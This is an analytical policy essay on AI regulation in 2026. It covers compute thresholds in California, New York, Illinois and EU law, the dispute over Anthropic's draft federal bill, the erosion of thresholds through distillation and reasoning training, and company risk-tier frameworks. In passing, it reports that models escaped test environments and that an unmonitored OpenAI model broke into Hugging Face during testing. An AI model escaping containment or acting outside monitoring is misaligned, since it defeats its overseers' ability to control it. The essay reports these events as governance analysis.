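By the summer of 2026, New York had adopted the language of California's definition, and Illinois had matched it in SB 315. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, matched it too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If one state changed its compute threshold alone, its definition would no longer match the others.

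Changing the number would place only a modest burden on companies. A company whose models exceed both the old and the new number would notice no difference, and companies that operate in both Europe and America already deal with 10^25 in one and 10^26 in the other. The wish for harmony helps explain why new laws copied 10^26, but it is a weaker reason for an existing law to keep it. It could also speed up a change. If Congress chose a different definition, California's department would have to recommend matching it wherever the law's purposes allowed, and other states might follow.

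Congress could also override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Act would override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, as would a rival draft by Anthropic. Either bill could replace three state thresholds at once, much as Britain switched to metric measures in Pierson's example.

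Changing the rules again might then be harder. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for the evaluators who check models, or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. So far, however, no such bill has become law, and Illinois legislated despite the prospect of one.

The last possible cause is fear of reopening a bargain. SB 53 was a compromise. Its supporters gave up audits, high penalties and the attorney general's power to get a law at all. Both sides might prefer to leave it alone in case the other gains more from new negotiations. This fear seems weak, because in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

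Then in November the governor's own administration recommended much stricter rules, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments. The main proposals concern duties and powers, not the compute threshold. But if legislators reopen SB 53 in 2027 to add duties, they will have the department's first report on the definitions, and they could change the threshold in the same bill with little extra effort.

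### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

The most prominent American proposal to depart from 10^26 came from a company that the existing laws already covered. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions to be covered:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
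- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue figure would rise with inflation. Anthropic said only that the conditions reflected its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It said a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because the compute needed to train such a model may fall. It also wanted a government agency to review the conditions at least once a year but left open whether the agency could change them itself.

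On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it the next day in an X post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) partly reproduces. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

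Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on small firms and independent developers that rich laboratories could easily absorb, giving the laboratories an advantage. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

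The financial conditions in the June framework answer most of this objection. A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earned $40 million a year and spent $200 million on research would exceed the compute threshold but meet neither financial test, so the framework would not cover it. No independent developer would come close to meeting either test. Clark estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, one percent of the research spending in the second test. Almost any company that meets a financial condition could therefore afford to exceed 10^25, so the financial tests would mostly determine who is covered.

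Sacks has a better case about companies that are large but not at the frontier. A software company might sell $600 million of AI products a year and train its own model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of what the leading models use. Anthropic's framework would cover that company, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt it. More companies will reach this position over time, because the revenue condition rises with inflation rather than with the growth of the AI market. This partly supports Sacks's use of the word "eventually", but these companies are not small and do not make up most of Silicon Valley.

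Sacks was criticizing the October bill, however, not the June framework. The closest link between the two is a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Sacks was wrong about small firms if the draft kept both financial tests, and right if it kept only the 10^25 threshold. Cimino's description makes it much more likely that the draft kept both tests, but it is too general to confirm what the legal definition contains.

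Advocates of stricter regulation also attacked the draft, but the compute threshold was not their main concern. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption wording, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

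The dispute suggests another reason the United States may keep the 10^26 threshold. Opponents can present any lower number as an attack on startups, even when a bill's financial conditions protect startups. A sponsor can avoid that argument by keeping 10^26, and the law would still cover nearly all of the companies that matter most, since the leading developers exceed that threshold.

### Applying the test for entrenchment

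SB 53 uses 10^26 partly because of that number's history. A legislator starting today, with no existing rule to match, would probably not choose it to meet the law's stated aim of covering models at the frontier, because the leading models use about ten times as much compute. A legislator more concerned with covering any model capable of catastrophic harm might choose a lower number. Anthropic did so when it chose 10^25, although that number also had a precedent in the AI Act.

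It is harder to show that the threshold of 10^26 operations is entrenched. The best evidence is that legislators in both California and New York rewrote the conditions around the number but left it in place. California also removed a power to change the definition and instead required a report that the legislature is free to ignore. But there is no sign that anyone in either state tried to change the number and failed, so legislators may have kept it because nobody objected.

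The number has stood for three years, since October 2023, but the state laws that use it are newer. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law follows in January 2027, the same month California's first scheduled review is due. The threshold may be unchanged simply because it has not yet been reviewed.

The 2027 session in California will provide better evidence. If the legislature adopts a new number recommended by the department, the threshold was never entrenched. If it debates the recommendation and rejects it for good reasons, keeping 10^26 will be a deliberate choice. It would be troubling if a well-supported recommendation failed because legislators ran out of time or because companies that would be newly covered blocked it. In Europe, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, so the reasons it gives for keeping or changing the number will be more informative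 than the number's survival alone.

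## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

Training compute still separates the companies at the frontier from nearly everyone else, but it has become a poor guide to which models are the most capable. When European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, the strongest models were roughly the ones that had taken the most computation to train. Developers have since found ways to improve models while adding little or nothing to the compute that laws count. A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations now misses models whose abilities would once have required that much training, and it captures unremarkable models because computing budgets have grown.

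### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for compute in detail. They argued that it was the most suitable measure then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention, and they gave six reasons:

- **It tracks capability.** A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be better at other tasks too.
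- **It is easy to calculate** from a model's design or from records of hardware use.
- **It is hard to reduce without making the model worse.** For a given design and training method, less compute means less ability. A developer could more easily hold down its score on a particular test.
- **Developers can estimate it before training starts**, so they can have protection against theft in place during the run.
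- **Outsiders can check it.** A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.
- **It rises with cost**, which keeps universities and small firms out of the rules. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run at about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25.

The first reason matters most. Heim and Koessler described it as a chain of correlations, in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose as they grew further, and an ability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can respond. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

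They therefore proposed using it only as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Other laws use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although the number of users doesn't measure harm.

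### Reasoning training

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They also advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total.

Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared o1, at its highest setting, with GPT-4o, which they believed was its starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77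 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent.

They estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and they think performance would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used that extra compute for more pre-training instead. If GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, o1's total would be under 4.2 × 10^25. Both models would be above the European threshold and below the American one, and an official who saw only the totals would think they were almost equally capable.

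This comparison is imperfect because the compute figures and the shared starting point are outside estimates, and because o1 used more compute to answer the test questions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because its developer measured the same model throughout. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

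Reasoning training also made it possible to build a better model without a larger training run. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that progress had come to depend much less on pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's models after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), two of the models, GPT-4o and o3,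 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The curve may be unreliable. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons between earlier and later models, and the company admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape results from how it was measured. But an error in the loss data would not explain the jump in test scores from GPT-4o to o1.

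SB 53 and the AI Act count reinforcement learning towards total training compute, but this solves only part of the problem. In 2025, the compute developers used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that began at a tenth of pre-training compute could have matched it within half a year, and the totals would then rise again. But an operation used for reasoning training can add far more capability than one used for pre-training, and these laws count both equally.

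### Computation that the totals leave out

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible next word. These are more informative than the single word that appears in ordinary text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute.

Suppose a developer uses 10^27 operations to train a teacher model that it never sells, then distills it into a product with 3 percent as many operations, or 3 × 10^25. If only the student's own run counts, the product falls below the American threshold, even though its abilities come from a run ten times the threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so its ratio may not hold for current models, but developers still use distillation. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth.

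Rules also differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. The AI Act includes it in a model's total, while the 2023 executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data used about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Developers also train separate reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind say current rules leave out this compute entirely.

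A model can also perform better after training ends if its user lets it compute for longer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters spends about 10^14 operations on a 500-token answer, and about 4 × 10^15 if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The second answer takes about forty times as much computation and may solve a problem that the first could not, yet the model's training compute is the same. Web search and coding tools can also improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute.

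Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes one limit on this route. If a model needed a great deal of computation during use to become dangerous, perhaps only the owners of large clusters could supply it. Large clusters are easier for regulators to find than copies of a model.

Distillation and reasoning training qualify Heim and Koessler's third reason. Heim and Koessler said that a developer can't cut compute without losing capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but these techniques change the method. Developers may use them just to make models cheaper to run, but a developer that wanted to avoid a law could move work from the stages the law counts to the ones it ignores.

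Outside verification of training compute is still mostly hypothetical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and US schemes relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A single long run in one data center is the easiest part of the total to verify, but such runs are a shrinking part of how developers build models.

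### Most Claude models of 2026

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders usually have to estimate such figures from hardware and spending, so even a rough statement from inside a leading company is useful.

Anthropic's models are among the strongest on the market, yet by this account most of its 2026 releases fell below the training-compute threshold that California, New York and South Korea use to identify advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used at least five times as much training compute as most of the Claude models released a year later.

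However, "most" allows for exceptions, and any exceptions may be the most capable models. If Anthropic's few largest models exceeded 10^26 and its small ones did not, the threshold would be working roughly as intended. An upper limit also doesn't give any model's total, which could be 2 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^25. Its meaning also depends on whether the totals include reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of any larger teacher model. Without those details, the statement shows that a leading developer can keep most of its product range below the threshold, but not that its best model is below it.

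One model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53, so Anthropic's safety framework would still be subject to the law. But the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover Anthropic's models below that threshold. The European threshold would cover any of those models above 10^25. This may be one reason Anthropic proposed 10^25 for the United States, the number at the center of this autumn's dispute.

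### How quickly a threshold erodes

Researchers describe better training methods by how much they reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

With a threefold fall each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026. That is below even the European threshold. (No public model had used 10^26 operations in 2023, so the starting point is hypothetical.)

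The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, gives two similar figures alongside it: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate that other researchers derived from falling prices. The three figures confirm one another less than their similarity suggests, because a guess, a price trend and a set of test results do not measure the same thing.

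More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Across these lines, the compute required fell by a median of sixteenfold a year and a weighted average of sixtyfold.

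*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports experiments with old and new model designs, implies a lower figure of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of around 10^23 operations. This excludes gains from better data and post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 |
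| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 9 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^23 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the prices Clark assumed in 2024, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $104,000, which a small company or a wealthy individual could pay. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the run would cost about $13 million.

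The middle and lower rows deserve caution. Developers rarely publish compute totals, and tests stop being useful before they can show a long trend, so some of the lines rest on a handful of models. The Epoch AI article acknowledges that a critic's correction could make one of its author's earlier estimates up to nine times too fast. Some developers also train their models towards popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

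The benefit of a new method can also depend on the size of the run. In the experiments with old and new designs, the transformer, the basis of today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, part of the apparently steady invention came from budgets growing large enough to exploit a few old ideas. Small runs would then benefit less, and the smallest totals in the table would be too low. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

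The catch-up rate is arguably the right one for a law about dangerous abilities, even though it includes gains from copying stronger models. A regulator worried about a novice making a pathogen cares how little compute it takes to produce a model that helps, regardless of whether the reduction came from a better algorithm or from distillation. The exact rate remains very uncertain, but every estimate puts the 2026 requirement at no more than one-eighth of 10^26.

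### The acceleration of 2026

Most of these estimates use data from before 2026, and pre-training progress has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

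OpenAI published losses but not compute totals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Larger runs would mean that compute has regained some of its connection with capability, while better methods would mean that fixed thresholds are losing effectiveness faster than the table suggests.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a general speed-up in research. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and began to use computing power it already had. This would be a one-time recovery, with both larger runs and better methods. The explanation fits the flat stretch before 2026, but gw presents it only as the default that other explanations must improve on.

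Capability measures and OpenAI's pre-training loss began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which arrived while the loss was nearly flat. When the loss later began to fall quickly, two broad capability indices stayed on trend. As a hypothesis to explain this gap, METR researchers suggested in early December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

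In Heim and Koessler's chain, loss is one link closer to capability than compute is. If loss and capability can change at such different times, compute is unlikely to be a better indicator of capability than loss is.

This also weakens the case for replacing compute with loss. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and cross them only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that developers could game the measure. Unlike compute,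 loss is also hard to compare between companies that use different data and tokenize text differently.

### More models above the same number

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, while larger budgets and cheaper chips push more models over any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler cited research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. On that trend, their $7 million run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $3.5 million by the summer of 2026.

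Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold by the end of 2028. They worked from the total supply of computing power down to individual models:

1. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure blends a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold, which they gave three times the weight, with a historical rate of 6.3-fold.
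2. They assigned 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest went to running models and to research.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 percent of it.
4. They drew models at random within each size range until the compute for that range ran out, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

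In 2023, for example, models trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 operations used about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. That was enough to train two or three models at the top of the range or two dozen at the bottom.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
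| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives the median forecast and, in brackets, the range that Kumar and Manning considered 90 percent likely. They also counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. That number stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, because the cutoff rises with the largest run.

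When the two researchers applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to the same years. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Its count for 10^25 reached 33 that June, already above the bottom of the method's range for the end of the year. The June count is now eighteen months old and includes only models whose compute outsiders could learn or estimate.

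The forecasts could be too low or too high. The medians are probably too low because the underlying database lists only notable models and so misses some. But the method also assumes that developers still put most of their training compute into a few very large models. Reasoning training and distillation give them reasons to release smaller ones, and McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic has done so. The forecasts for 10^26 may therefore be too high.

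The number of models subject to legal requirements will also differ from these totals, because some Chinese models are never sold in Europe or America, image generators may not count as general-purpose, and the rules may cover companies that modify someone else's model. Still, an office that planned to supervise the handful of models that were above 10^25 FLOP in 2023 should expect well over a hundred by 2028.

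### Hooker's objection and the defense of a filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accepted that she had identified real problems but thought she had mistaken the purpose of the thresholds. They saw the thresholds as a filter, which can work without measuring danger as long as it is inexpensive to apply, gives a clear answer early and sends the right models to people who can examine them properly.

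This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. A developer whose translation system crosses 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission and may contest the presumption, which is a manageable burden. But the burden grows with the number of models, and if there are 165, the regulator may have too little time for the few that matter.

A compute threshold works less well for dangerous models that fall below it, because they never reach the better tests. In 2024, defenders could answer that such models were unlikely, since new dangers would appear first in the largest training runs. That is probably still true of the first model to gain a new ability. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's writers, despite their criticisms, expect frontier capabilities to keep emerging where developers use the most compute. It is much less true of models that follow a year or two later, when the same ability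 takes little compute to achieve.

Whether a threshold is too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose. If a legislature wants to cover only models at the frontier, 10^26 operations is already too low. If it wants to cover every model with an ability that would have required 10^26 operations in 2023, the threshold should be near 10^23 by the best current estimate, which would also cover a great many harmless models.

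Regular updates to the threshold could handle either kind of drift if it occurred alone. The joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers says of pre-training that governments could revise the threshold from time to time if more efficient algorithms were the only change. Reasoning training, distillation and computation at the time of use are harder to accommodate, because two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in capability. A legislature can adjust for that only by changing what it counts or adding a second measure.

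## How did company risk tiers become part of the law?

Since 2023, AI companies have used another measure, sorting models in their safety policies by what the models can do. Each level, or risk tier, describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy, and the European Union expects much the same. Both let each company define its own tiers.

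### The first three frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give real help with biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards were harder to specify for models several generations away.

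The levels were loosely modeled on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment that US laboratories use for microbes. Level 1 covers organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill and requires only an ordinary bench and sink. Level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola, and staff may have to wear suits with their own air supply. The appeal of the analogy is that dangerous work can continue as long as the precautions increase with the danger.

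But a laboratory usually knows what a microbe can do before ordering a sample, and public health agencies publish guidance on how to classify it. An AI company has to find out what its model can do after making it, and it grades the model itself. Biologists also use separate scales for microbes (risk groups) and laboratories (biosafety levels). Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, then restricted it to safeguards in October 2024.

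OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024. Its tiers, called Critical Capability Levels, mark where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards.

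### Three definitions of help with biological weapons

All three companies have a tier for models that help people with little expertise make weapons that already exist. The table compares the definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's original framework.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
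|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI (2025), "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Non-experts | Develop known biological threats | Other means of causing severe harm |

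OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions describe nearly the same people but different outcomes. If a model guided a chemistry graduate through making a known poison that could kill a dozen people, it would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophe. Anthropic's definition also includes deploying the weapon, so a model that helped only with laboratory work might not meet it.

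Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, small additions from successive models count together toward the threshold. If a company instead compared each model with the best tools already on the market, every new model might add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold.

The definitions diverge further at the next tier. OpenAI's "Critical" tier covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a regulated or new pathogen without human help. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model that ran an automated laboratory and produced a known, regulated virus would be Critical for OpenAI but would not meet Anthropic's test, which concerns only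 new weapons.

The consequences differ even more. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at its Critical tier until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing models, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

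### What the revisions added and removed

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, while the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 had not changed.

| Date | Company | Added | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Tier for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests fixed in advance; automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided; testing every three months (now six) |
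| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Tier for help to state weapons programs | Promise to define the next level's tests by the time a model reached the current level |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Self-improvement as its own category; criteria for choosing categories | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological tiers; the "low" and "medium" levels |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing | Protection against sophisticated insiders at ASL-3 |
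| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Public safety goals; regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever rivals do |
| Apr–July 2026 | Anthropic | Power for its oversight trust to request outside reviews | Unredacted reports for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 employees) |

Several of Anthropic's changes came just as a commitment began to constrain it. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its updates page that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its new policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the short deadline made teams test often rather than well. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main biological danger came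 from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The 2026 version makes that commitment depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will also delay such a model if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one.

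Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so test results made a weak public case for action. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since the research institute RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

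*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that honesty about such limits is on balance better than commitments a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic's tier for automated AI research kept the same heading while its definition changed. In February 2026 the company described the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. So if AI made research four times as productive while new ideas became four times as hard to find, this part of the definition would not be met. Anthropic admitted that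 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's revision and the Astra model

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also changed which models the company could release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, when it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The 2023 limit already applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

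More significantly, a new clause allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning ten months later.

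A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the framework didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, which left the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance.

The first real case involving the strictest tier came in August 2026. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's new safeguards to Astra and to an incident in which one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging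 Face during testing.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computation. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Any system of tiers has this weakness, since a company that misjudges a model's abilities will also choose the wrong safeguards.

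In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. Fortune (2026) reported on September 8 that the rollout had begun days earlier.

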